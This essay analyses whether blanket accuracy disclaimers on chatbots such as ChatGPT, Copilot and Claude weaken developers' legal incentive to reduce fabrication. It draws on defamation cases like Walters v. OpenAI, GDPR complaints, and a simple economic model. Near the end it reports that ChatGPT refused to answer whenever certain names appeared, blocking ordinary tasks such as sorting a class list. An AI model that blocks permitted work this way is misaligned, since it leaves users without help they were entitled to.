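# Do blanket accuracy disclaimers weaken incentives to make language models truthful?

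## What accuracy disclaimers say and which legal rules they meet

An accuracy disclaimer is a notice that an AI system's output may be wrong. Most companies that offer a chatbot to the public use one. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, a page from a service that monitors online terms, reports that 281 of 343 platforms have a clause of this kind. Most such notices are blanket disclaimers, whose wording stays the same whatever the question and however unreliable the answer. A specific warning concerns a particular answer, subject or known weakness, for instance a note that the model could not open the document a user linked to.

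Companies also rely on these notices in court. If judges accept a general warning as a defense against claims over false output, the developer (the company that builds the model or the AI product) may have less reason to spend money on making the output true. How much less depends partly on what users see and partly on which legal rule a claimant invokes.

### Wording and placement

The most visible notice appears next to the box where users type. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief from the Georgia defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a line below ChatGPT's text box in May 2023 warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Users of the free version saw another warning when they signed up or logged in. Microsoft (2026), in a note on its Copilot chatbot dated 18 August, writes that it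 reminds users in the interface and documentation that Copilot can make mistakes. Everyone who types a question can see such a line, but researchers have found reasons to doubt that all users read it.

Search is different because readers may see AI output without asking for it. Google places AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, among its search results when its systems determine that one would help. Users cannot turn the feature off; they can only filter the results to web links after each search. Google writes near the top of the feature's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that responses "may include mistakes" and, further down, that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Readers have to leave the search results to find that blunter warning. Popular Science's *Study* quotes the fine print on the summaries themselves as "AI can make mistakes,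 so double-check responses."

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reports that this label was a small "Check important info" in April 2025, and that Google tested a much larger notice at the foot of the summary that November. The placement drew criticism for health questions because, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google showed a warning only to people who pressed "Show more", and put it below all the additional advice in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but replied that the summaries themselves often recommend medical attention. That reply is partly fair, because a sentence about seeing a doctor, inside an answer about a symptom, is much closer to a specific warning than the label is.

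The longest disclaimers are in the terms of use, which bind users and which other people have little reason to read. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, users agree not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information" and to evaluate it before they use or share it. They also agree not to use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as hiring, lending or housing. Anthropic asks more of Claude users, who should not rely on any output without "independently confirming" its accuracy. OpenAI's clause allows users to rely on ChatGPT as one source among several, but Anthropic's hardly allows them to rely on Claude at all, since a user who has confirmed an answer elsewhere is relying on the confirmation.

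Microsoft (2025) went further in the Copilot terms that took effect on 24 October of that year, which say that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice and use it at their own risk. When the line was ridiculed online, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a companion to Bing search and promised to change it at the next update, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. A similar phrase had been in the terms since 2023. Microsoft (2026), in its summary of changes to its general services agreement from 30 September, lists a renamed Copilot section and does not mention entertainment, but the phrase belongs to the separate Copilot terms. The company's August note recommends Copilot for research, comparing products, and drafting and sending email.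 That is hard to reconcile with the entertainment clause, and a court that gave weight to the clause would have to decide which description a user would have believed.

These terms do not cover every user. OpenAI has separate terms for business customers and for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Microsoft's consumer terms do not normally cover the version of Copilot it sells to workplaces. Businesses that offer someone else's model to their own customers, known as deployers, choose their own notices, so those customers may use the model without seeing anything its developer wrote about accuracy.

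### Why language models fabricate

A language model generates text by estimating which words are likely to follow the words so far. Developers train it on vast amounts of text and then adjust it with human feedback on its answers. This basic procedure does not require the model to look up a fact before stating it. When the training text covers a subject often and consistently, the likely words tend to be true. For an obscure lawsuit or a little-known person, the model can still produce fluent text in the right format with invented names, dates and a case number. OpenAI acknowledges in its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that the likeliest words "may not be the most factually accurate". False output that the model presents as fact without support in its sources or training data is called fabrication or, in common usage, hallucination. Access to web pages reduces the problem but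 does not remove it. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot may misrepresent even high-authority sources. Benchmarks that reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance make the problem worse.

How much of this a developer could prevent is disputed. Christopher Jules White, whose expert report OpenAI used in its defence in the Georgia case, considered it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might err. He also thought it technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of output as the model generates it. His report concerned the technology of 2024. Even if nobody can prevent every error, that doesn't settle the question at issue, which is whether a developer could prevent many more of them at reasonable cost.

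Discussions of truthful AI mix up two virtues, factual reliability and honesty about uncertainty. Factual reliability is how often a system's factual statements are true, and it includes the system's willingness to decline when it does not know. Honesty about uncertainty is a match between the confidence a system expresses and its actual chance of being right. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions. Model A answers 95 correctly and states all 100 answers with equal confidence. Model B answers 85 correctly, but it marks 20 answers as doubtful, and those include 14 of its 15 errors. Model A is more reliable, but a user who checks only the answers marked as doubtful would miss five errors from Model A and one from Model B.

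Unlike Model B's marks, a blanket disclaimer applies equally to all 100 answers, so the user learns that some are wrong but gets no help in finding them. How an answer reads is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Anthropic cautions that false outputs may look accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity".

Developers also do not always judge a product by its accuracy. Microsoft defines Copilot's performance as whether it works "as users expect", reasoning that two people can disagree about how useful the same output is. That definition may be sensible for poems and birthday messages, but for a question about a drug dose it leaves out whether the answer is correct, which matters most.

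### The legal rules on false output

Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime will usually consider a defamation claim. Under American law, as OpenAI summarised it for Georgia, the claimant must show a false statement of fact that reached at least one other person, fault by the defendant, and a right to damages. The statement must also be defamatory, meaning that a reasonable reader could understand it in context as stating damaging facts about the claimant. Obvious satire fails this test. OpenAI argued that a claim also fails if the people who read the statement did not believe it.

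The fault that a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, which means that the defendant didn't take the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same position. A public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite.

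The US Supreme Court introduced the actual malice standard in 1964, in a case about a newspaper. The standard fits newspapers well because a person approved the text, and a court can ask what that person knew. Normally no employee reads a chatbot's output before the user does, so there is no such person. Notice, meaning a complaint to the developer about a particular false output, matters so much in these disputes because once it arrives, somebody at the company knows about the output. Microsoft has a "Report a Concern" page for legal objections to what Copilot produces. The page is convenient for complainants, but it also gives the company knowledge that it might later have to account for.

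Other countries have different rules. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Inforrm, a British media law blog, said in July 2026 that this would be difficult to show if only one user saw the output and did not believe it.

A user harmed by acting on false output has different claims, in ordinary negligence and product liability. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage caused by the breach. Reliance is central to this claim, and means acting on an output or accepting it as true. Telling a pollster that chatbots seem trustworthy does not count as reliance. In product liability, American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a cracked neck. A design defect affects every unit, and the usual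 test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about such a risk.

Fabrication is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect, because a model that fabricates is normally working as its developer built it. A product liability claim is therefore likely to be about design (the developer could have trained the model to decline more often, or to check its sources) or about warnings. A blanket disclaimer directly addresses a claim about warnings, but its effect on a claim about design is much less clear. Product liability also mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, so it offers little to someone whose only loss is to their reputation.

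### Three legal functions of a disclaimer

Lawyers use the same few words about mistakes for three separate purposes, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A disclaimer can serve as a warning, which is useful because a user who knows that an answer may be wrong can check it. In a negligence claim, the developer can cite the warning as part of the care it took and argue that a user who ignored it was careless. All of this assumes that the warning reached someone who could act on it.

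An accuracy disclaimer can also be part of a contractual exclusion of liability. OpenAI provides its services "as is", does not warrant that they will be accurate, and excludes liability for indirect and consequential damages. It caps its total liability under the terms at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone on the free version is $100, however large the loss. OpenAI acknowledges that some states and countries do not allow such limits. Unlike a warning, an exclusion can work without being read, because a user who never opened the terms may still have agreed to them, but it binds only the parties to the contract.

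Finally, a disclaimer can change how readers interpret a statement. If the surrounding words make clear that an accusation may be nonsense, a reasonable reader may not take it as fact, in which case it has no defamatory meaning. OpenAI relied on a 1980 federal appeals ruling that courts "must give weight to cautionary terms" that a publisher uses. Some of the precedents it cited concern hedges attached to the disputed claim, such as "we believe" or "we do not know". At least one involved a general disclaimer about the accuracy of a whole report, which is closer to the line under a chat box. Readers' interpretations can change, though. Inforrm expects users to increasingly treat AI output as authoritative despite disclaimers, which would make it harder for a court to find that a reasonable reader discounted the text.

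A person defamed by a chatbot has usually neither seen the warning nor agreed to the terms, because somebody else typed the question and read the answer. An exclusion clause cannot bar that person's claim, although Microsoft requires Copilot users to indemnify it for claims arising from their use of the product, so it could try to recover the money from whoever shared the output. The warning does not protect the defamed person either, because they cannot double-check output they do not know exists. A disclaimer can affect their claim only by changing how the output is understood. The court looks at how the reader would have understood the words, so a notice addressed to the reader can defeat the claim of someone who never had the chance to see it.

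## The argument that disclaimers weaken the incentive

A notice that can defeat the claim of someone who never saw it is worth a lot to a developer, and it costs almost nothing to put one line of text under the chat box. Reducing false answers is expensive. It can involve training the model to decline more often, paying for better sources, or checking answers against those sources before the user sees them, and some of these measures also make the product slower or less helpful. The notice doesn't make any answer more accurate, but it may lower the chance that the developer has to pay for the harm that false answers do. A developer that expects to pay for less of that harm saves less by preventing it, and so will spend less on prevention.

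This reasoning comes from the economics of accident law, which Steven Shavell set out in 1987. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the core idea that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that where several parties can each reduce it, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in doing so.

The economic analyses cited in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) tend to conclude that the developer can usually prevent harm from AI at the lowest cost. They conclude this more firmly where the developer knows much more about the system than the business that operates it. But *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), which compared the terms of six generative AI services, found that all six made users liable for the output, especially towards third parties, and that no provider accepted liability for it. None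 of the terms explained how users could control what a model produces when they can reach it only through the service.

### A model of the developer's choice

A small calculation shows how the effect works and how large it could be. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real company.

Suppose a developer spends e million dollars on accuracy, and its product then produces 1000/(1+e) harmful falsehoods. With no spending, it produces 1,000. The first million dollars cuts that to 500, but the tenth removes only about nine, because the developer makes the easy improvements first. Each falsehood does $100,000 of harm, so the total harm is 100/(1+e) million dollars.

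The developer does not expect to pay for all of this. Let q be the share that it does expect to pay, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Its total cost, again in millions, is then

e + 100q/(1+e).

As the developer spends more on accuracy, the first term rises and the second falls. The total cost is lowest when one more dollar spent on accuracy saves exactly one dollar in expected payments. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives 1 = 100q/(1+e)², so 1+e = 10√q and e = 10√q − 1. At that level of spending, 100/√q falsehoods remain.

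| Share of harm the developer pays (q) | Spending on accuracy | Falsehoods left | Total harm | Developer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | 100 | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| 0.25 | $4m | 200 | $20m | $5m | $15m |
| 0.04 | $1m | 500 | $50m | $2m | $48m |

Suppose a disclaimer cuts q from 1 to 0.25. The developer's total bill for accuracy spending and payments falls from $19 million to $9 million, but the total cost to society, which is accuracy spending plus harm, rises from $19 million to $24 million. Spending a fifth million on accuracy would still be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent about 33 falsehoods and $3.3 million of harm. But it would save the developer only about $830,000 in payments, so the developer doesn't spend it. If q falls to 0.01, the developer spends nothing on accuracy.

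No legal system comes close to q = 1, because many victims never find out about the falsehood and many who do cannot afford to sue. In this model, a disclaimer matters more where liability is already weak. If q starts at 0.04 and a disclaimer halves it, the number of falsehoods rises from 500 to about 707, a larger increase than when q falls from 1 to 0.25.

That result and the exact figures in the table depend on the assumed curve. The direction of the effect requires only that some spending reduces falsehoods and that the developer responds to what it expects to pay. If spending did not improve accuracy at all, q would affect only who paid for the harm.

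### Losses that customers do not feel

Developers have reasons besides liability to care about errors. A customer who loses money on a bad answer may cancel the subscription, so the developer bears some of that loss even if no court orders it to pay. But a person whom the answer falsely accuses of a crime may have no subscription to cancel. The customer who asked may never learn that the accusation was false and, if it concerns a stranger, may have little reason to find out. If no customer complains, nearly all of the pressure on the developer has to come from liability, so a low q does the most damage when the victim is an outsider.

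In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and found that most harmed people other than the user. They cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system, so generative AI may differ from older AI in whom it harms.

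The figure supports the argument less than it seems to, though. Malicious use was a common cause of the 499 incidents, and a warning about accuracy is irrelevant when the user is deliberately deceiving others. Li and colleagues also warn that their data are probably not representative, and they coded the worst case when a report did not establish that harm had occurred. It is safe to conclude that generative AI often harms people who are not using it, but it is still unclear how much of that harm comes from fabrication.

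Against outsiders, a disclaimer has to work by changing how readers understand the accusation. Several lawyers deny that it should.

### The gossip and the newspaper

Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia, was an outsider in this sense. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented a case in which the group's founder accused Walters of embezzling its money, and supplied the full text of a complaint. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Riehl was a longtime friend of Walters and sat on the foundation's board, and that OpenAI said he never repeated the story as true.

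OpenAI relied on its warnings in its defense. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters's lawyer, Monroe (2025), called the company "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who starts each story by admitting that it may not be true. Monroe argued that the law of libel would be very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability.

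The comparison is good and, if anything, generous to OpenAI. The gossip at least attaches the caveat to the story in question, which a blanket disclaimer does not. Monroe used this difference against the precedents OpenAI had cited, several of which involved speakers giving opinions or predictions. ChatGPT had presented the accusations against Walters as fact, with only a generic warning elsewhere on the page. Monroe also cited a Georgia ruling that even the label "novel" does not protect a publisher if readers could reasonably take the text to describe real events. He argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people do not read a research tool's output as fiction.

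Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, gives the fullest version of the legal argument in his article *Large Libel Models?*. He reprinted the relevant part on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*. He imagines a gossip paper, the Daily Tattler, which carelessly reports a "rumor" that a doctor has a conviction for child molestation. Some patients believe it and leave. The doctor cannot sue them for leaving, even if they were gullible or should have checked, but can sue the paper. Libel law holds publishers responsible even when readers are too trusting, as long as a reasonable reader would see the statement as a factual assertion.

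Volokh then shows that the point is well settled for human speakers. Someone who repeats an accusation is liable for it even if they call it a rumour. According to the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, they are liable even if they expressly say they do not believe it. Courts allow narrow exceptions, such as for warning a friend that her employee is rumoured to be a thief. Those exceptions would be unnecessary if adding "this may be wrong" were enough to avoid liability. Nor could a newspaper protect itself by stating on its front page that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information, which is roughly the print equivalent of the notice under a chat box.

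Volokh accepts that a disclaimer may work if it really presents a text as fiction or parody, because such a text makes no factual claim. But the makers of ChatGPT and Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, did not describe them as producing fiction, which he thought would be "a poor business model". They promoted the chatbots as generally reliable and admitted a risk of error, as a newspaper might.

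In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) noticed the same mixture on Google's app store, where OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as giving "Instant Answers". A company that wants to profit from being believed is in an awkward position when it argues in court that nobody should have believed it.

Monroe also argued that the warnings were evidence against OpenAI. By constantly telling users that ChatGPT makes things up, he said, the company proved that it knew, and actual malice requires knowledge. If courts accepted this, a disclaimer would raise q, and developers would have a reason to remove warnings that some users find helpful. This is the weakest argument in the brief, because knowing that a system sometimes errs is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. Henderson and colleagues thought that general knowledge of the problem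 might not be enough, and Volokh doubts that courts would find actual malice on that basis. He argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a company's refusal to act after receiving actual notice of a particular falsehood could establish actual malice. A disclaimer would do little to protect a company that had refused to act after such notice.

### Duties that do not depend on the reader

In defamation law, a disclaimer can help the defendant because liability depends partly on what a reader would have understood. The reader's understanding matters much less under a rule that simply requires information to be accurate.

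The data protection group noyb relied on such a rule in its March 2025 complaint about OpenAI to Norway's data protection authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children and sentenced to 21 years, but correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. American defamation law would offer him little on those facts because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, a person who looks himself up and finds a libel has not yet been defamed.

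The complaint instead cites the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. Noyb argues that OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes cannot replace that obligation. One of its lawyers, Kleanthi Sardeli, compared the notice to a company announcing that it does not comply with the law, when the law would still apply. A task force at the EU's data protection board had already taken a similar position, as Reuters reported in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. It said that measures to make users aware of ChatGPT's limits were useful for avoiding misinterpretation but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

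In the model's terms, noyb was asking for a cost that the disclaimer could not reduce. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its language model, and it suggested a fine. However, a complaint gives only one side's reading of the law. This rule also protects only personal data, so it would not help a user who is told the wrong drug dose.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry more about what they call careless speech than about invented murders. By careless speech they mean plausible, confident answers with small errors, misleading references or a slanted choice of facts. They argue that although one such answer may hurt nobody in particular, millions of them over years degrade science, education and public debate. In a survey of EU law they found few duties to tell the truth, most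 of which apply only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They propose a new, broader duty on providers to minimise careless speech by aligning models with reliable evidence, drawing on a range of sources, and reporting publicly on how they do it, without any single public or private body deciding what is true.

Wachter and colleagues dismiss the usual disclaimers as "easily missed" and call the underlying issue "largely a problem of incentives". When a company builds a model for engagement and ease of use, factual content comes second. They add that developers and operators currently have incentives to build guardrails (restrictions on what a model will discuss or produce) to reduce their own liability, not to make systems truthful.

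If careless speech has no identifiable victim, nobody can sue over it, and q is near zero with or without a disclaimer. Even if courts gave disclaimers no weight, developers would have no more reason to correct these small errors. The case against disclaimers is therefore strongest for falsehoods that injure a particular person, who would have a good claim without the disclaimer.

### What the argument takes for granted

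Even for those falsehoods, the argument has premises that need evidence. One is that courts accept the disclaimer. If Volokh is right about the law and courts follow him, a disclaimer leaves q unchanged in defamation cases and so does not weaken the incentive. Henderson and colleagues also expected a disclaimer to protect a company only in very specific circumstances, where it made the user understand the output to be untrue. The argument therefore requires courts to be more receptive to disclaimers than these scholars thought they should be. At least one court has been, since the Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings when it ruled against Walters in May 2025.

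A disclaimer can also lower q without defeating a claim. John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees that a disclaimer does not defeat liability if a reasonable reader would still take the statement as fact. But he expects that prominent advice to verify the output could make judges and some juries sceptical about whether the statement caused any harm, and how much. He gives the example of a person who learns from a friend that a chatbot defames them but cannot show who else has seen the answer. Such a claimant would struggle to win anyway, and the disclaimer would make it harder. Lower awards and settlements reduce what a developer expects to pay, just as a claimant's defeat in court does, but they are much harder for outsiders to observe.

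The argument also assumes that users ignore the warning. Suppose instead that they heed it and check important answers, so that each falsehood does only $50,000 of harm. A developer with full liability would then spend about $6.1 million on accuracy instead of $9 million, and about 141 falsehoods would remain instead of 100. The disclaimer would have reduced spending on accuracy, but this should not be much of a concern, because the total cost of accuracy spending and harm would fall from $19 million to about $13 million. Lower spending is a loss to society when the warning reduces the developer's payments without reducing the harm.

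There is some evidence for that worse combination. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that a highly educated group of participants frequently ignored AI disclaimers or interpreted them as a sign of transparency. The second reaction may even increase readers' trust. Lawyers, whose work includes checking sources, have filed invented ChatGPT citations in court despite the warnings. Riehl testified that he found the accusations against Walters "very convincing" and did not know they were false until he had spoken to the foundation's founder. His case supports either side, because he believed the output enough to suspect a friend but still had enough doubt to check it.

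Henderson and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because the same warning will stay on the page long after errors have become rare, and each remaining error will surprise users more.

If users ignore warnings but courts still let those warnings limit developers' liability, the courts must be assuming that users read more carefully than they do. The incentive argument depends on this mistake. If courts judge users correctly, a warning protects the developer only when it works and so reduces the harm.

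The last premise is that liability makes developers spend money on accuracy. Volokh, in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, calls the threat of liability "an important tool" for pushing innovators towards safer designs. Economic theory does not guarantee this effect. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider that sells other firms access to its AI, making the provider liable for accidents changes neither its investment nor its profits. The provider raises its fees to cover the expected payments, and the firms pay the higher fees. The result assumes that liability costs rise in proportion to sales and that the provider charges by the token (a small chunk of text), so it does not prove that liability fails in general. It does show that the simple calculation omits an important factor, the developer's ability to pass liability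 costs on to customers.

Liability can also lead developers to spend money on measures that have little to do with truth. A developer wants to reduce its expected payments, and it can do so as effectively by having its model say less as by making the answers more accurate. Volokh fears that companies would limit what their models say about real people, including true statements. When noyb filed an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. Blocking stops a falsehood from reaching readers, but it is a poor result when the model could have given a correct answer.

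Correcting false output can even increase a company's legal risk. Henderson and colleagues note that a developer who keeps adjusting a model to remove harmful falsehoods creates evidence that it knew the model could produce them, while a company that looks less closely creates less evidence. They think courts could fix this by treating such work as reasonable care, which defeats a negligence claim, or by holding that every developer now knows its models fabricate, so a company would gain nothing by avoiding the evidence.

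## The argument that disclaimers do not weaken the incentive

In *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Clay Calvert argues that a Georgia court's ruling gives AI companies a reason both to warn users and to reduce errors. OpenAI had done both, and Judge Tracie Cason counted both in its favour. Calvert thinks the court rewarded the work on accuracy as reasonable care.

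Calvert also expects the ruling to make journalists more careful. If a reasonable reader wouldn't take ChatGPT's output as fact, a newspaper that prints it unchecked looks negligent. Anyone the newspaper defames would then have a better chance of winning a lawsuit against it than against OpenAI, which Calvert considers sound policy.

Calvert had been more worried five months earlier, before the ruling. In *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025), he predicted that if judges accepted OpenAI's argument about warnings, nobody could win a defamation suit against an AI company that posted enough of them. He wrote that letting a business escape liability "doesn't incentivize it to improve its product".

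Calvert's two positions are consistent only if a warning is not enough by itself, and the ruling is mixed on that. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's finding that OpenAI took reasonable care "based on both" its efforts to reduce fabrication and its warnings. But she also held that the output had no defamatory meaning, based on the warnings and what the journalist, Riehl, knew about ChatGPT, and wrote that this holding "alone is sufficient" for OpenAI to win. Calvert's later argument fairly describes her finding on negligence, but his earlier worry still applies to her finding on defamatory meaning, which did not depend on OpenAI's efforts to reduce fabrication.

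### A defence that requires care as well as a warning

The earlier model of the developer's choice, in which each falsehood does $100,000 of harm and q is the share of that harm the developer expects to pay for, shows how much depends on this.

Suppose courts excuse a developer completely if it posts a warning and also spends at least $9 million on accuracy, the amount that keeps the total cost to society lowest. The warning costs almost nothing, so a developer that complies pays $9 million in all. A developer that does not comply chooses the cheapest mix of spending and payments, as before. It spends 10√q − 1 on accuracy and pays 10√q for harm, which makes a total of

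20√q − 1.

At q = 0.36 this comes to $11 million, so the developer complies and saves $2 million. At q = 0.04 it comes to $3 million, so the developer ignores the standard. Complying and ignoring the standard cost the same at q = 0.25.

| What the defence requires | Falsehoods left at q = 0.36 | Falsehoods left at q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence available | 167 | 500 |
| A warning and $9m of care | 100 | 500 |
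| A warning and $4m of care | 200 | 500 |
| A warning alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second row supports Calvert, at least where liability is fairly strong. A developer that would have spent $5 million without the defence spends $9 million to qualify for it, because the extra spending removes its whole liability at once. A defence that includes a disclaimer can therefore improve accuracy. Where liability is weak, the same defence changes nothing, since few developers would pay $9 million to avoid $3 million in liability.

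In the last row, a developer can escape all liability with one line of text, so it has no legal reason to spend anything on accuracy, however large q was before.

In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) considers it an open question whether courts will give warnings as much weight once AI is more accurate and trusted. If courts give them less weight, some legal pressure will return, but a developer that improves its product will also weaken its own defence.

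### Who sets the standard of care

The model assumes that a court knows how much care to demand. Eric Goldman, an American law professor, doubts that courts will set that level independently of the companies they are judging. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he observes that OpenAI is so dominant that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it. Smaller developers without its resources might not meet it.

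The court compared OpenAI with its industry, an approach OpenAI had encouraged in its brief by quoting a Georgia precedent that the standard of care is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), the court found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert had shown that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to avoid such errors. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, also cites the company's lead over its industry as a reason it was not negligent.

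A defence that requires care can be worse for accuracy than no defence if the standard of care is too low. This can happen when a court compares a company with its competitors, because even the industry leader may do too little. In the table's third row, the court accepts $4 million of care because no competitor spends more. At q = 0.36, a developer would have spent $5 million without the defence. With it, the developer spends $4 million and leaves 200 falsehoods instead of 167.

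Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, and Goldman mocks him for it. A better prepared claimant could try to show that a known technique would have prevented the error at reasonable cost, even if the leading company had not adopted it. The words "to a substantial degree" leave some room for that argument. But Goldman points out that such disputes are expensive, because the parties have to argue about what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether the defendant should have adopted a newer method that works better. Many claimants could not afford this, which lowers q again.

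Competition might help maintain the incentive to make models truthful if courts compared each developer with its most careful rival, because one company's improvement would then raise the standard for all the others. If courts used typical practice as the standard instead, a developer would gain no legal advantage by doing better than the rest.

### Warnings as honest information

OpenAI argued in court that its warnings told users the truth about the product. It had noted limitations in its first announcement of ChatGPT, and it presented the later warnings as evidence that it "took care". Its expert argued that any attempt to mediate output in real time would "undercut the core benefits" of a language model, which can write something new in seconds. On this view, a warning lets users keep the speed and decide for themselves which answers to check. MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit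 Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reports that the company claimed in an earlier motion that there was a "near universal consensus" that responsible use of AI includes checking facts before using or sharing them.

OpenAI made these points as a defendant, but they also work as a policy argument. If liability should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, it should sometimes fall on the user. Riehl had the real complaint when he asked ChatGPT to summarise it, so he could easily check the summary, and Goldman notes that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. But Riehl also had ties to Walters and the foundation, and most people who read an accusation against a stranger have neither the document nor anyone to call.

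In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that suppress accuracy in AI systems. In its comment on the proposal, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, argues that a company does not deceive customers merely by advertising a chatbot as useful while clearly disclosing that it makes mistakes. The major developers promise neither certainty nor perfect accuracy, so in ICLE's view a reasonable consumer has little basis for expecting either.

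This is a good reason not to punish companies for warning people. But a blanket disclaimer is equally true of a model that is wrong 15% of the time and one that is wrong 5% of the time. A court that asks only whether the warning was honest gives the developer no credit for improving from one to the other.

Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for fabrication, which they regard as inevitable and sometimes even desirable. Under their proposal, developers would have to warn users how common fabrication is and keep search records for a limited time, so that claimants could prove harm to their reputation. In return, courts would treat developers as distributors of information, such as bookshops, which are generally liable only if they knew or should have known about the defamatory content. Courts would treat users who carelessly spread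 a fabrication like journalists who pass on defamation from an unreliable source.

The records would help claimants show who saw the output, so they might raise q for claims that follow a complaint. Neither duty requires the developer to reduce the model's fabrications before anyone complains.

### Answers that developers would withdraw

Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, is more concerned about what developers would do without protection from liability. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) starts with two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide that wrongly identified a species as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because authors might otherwise avoid any topic on which a mistake could injure someone.

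Tone thinks the danger is greater with chatbots. A newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, but a developer can't review every answer, so it would have to use blunt tools that might block entire subjects. He expects the most useful information to be lost first, such as how to spot a cavity or which chemicals to use to clean a bathroom. He thinks courts should treat general information from chatbots as "buyer beware", especially since chatbots are well known to fabricate.

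Defamation law creates a similar difficulty because it requires different degrees of fault for statements about public officials and private people. Volokh pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy that a model probably cannot reliably tell which it is writing about. A company that wanted to avoid negligence claims by private people might therefore soften its answers about politicians too. He also worried that AI companies might be unable to buy liability insurance, in which case the richest could cover their own losses but new competitors might stay out of the market.

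OpenAI has already withheld answers in this way. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that ChatGPT ended a conversation whenever certain names came up. The first was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. ChatGPT also blocked David Mayer, a common name, which would have prevented a teacher with a pupil of that name from using it to sort a class list. OpenAI called that block a glitch and removed it.

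Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that blocking a name may be the "least costly way" to avoid nuisance threats, though it concedes that the reasons for several blocks are speculation. It concludes that liability should fall on people who publish false output without checking it.

Hood's threat to OpenAI worked quickly despite ChatGPT's disclaimers. But OpenAI did not consistently block the names of people who sued it. Ars Technica found that the name Mark Walters did not stop the chatbot from responding.

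These arguments are a strong objection to making developers liable for every error. They are a much weaker reason to accept a general warning as a complete defence, because negligence law already provides a middle option by requiring only reasonable care. Cason rejected Walters's theory on the ground that it would have amounted to strict liability, or liability regardless of care.

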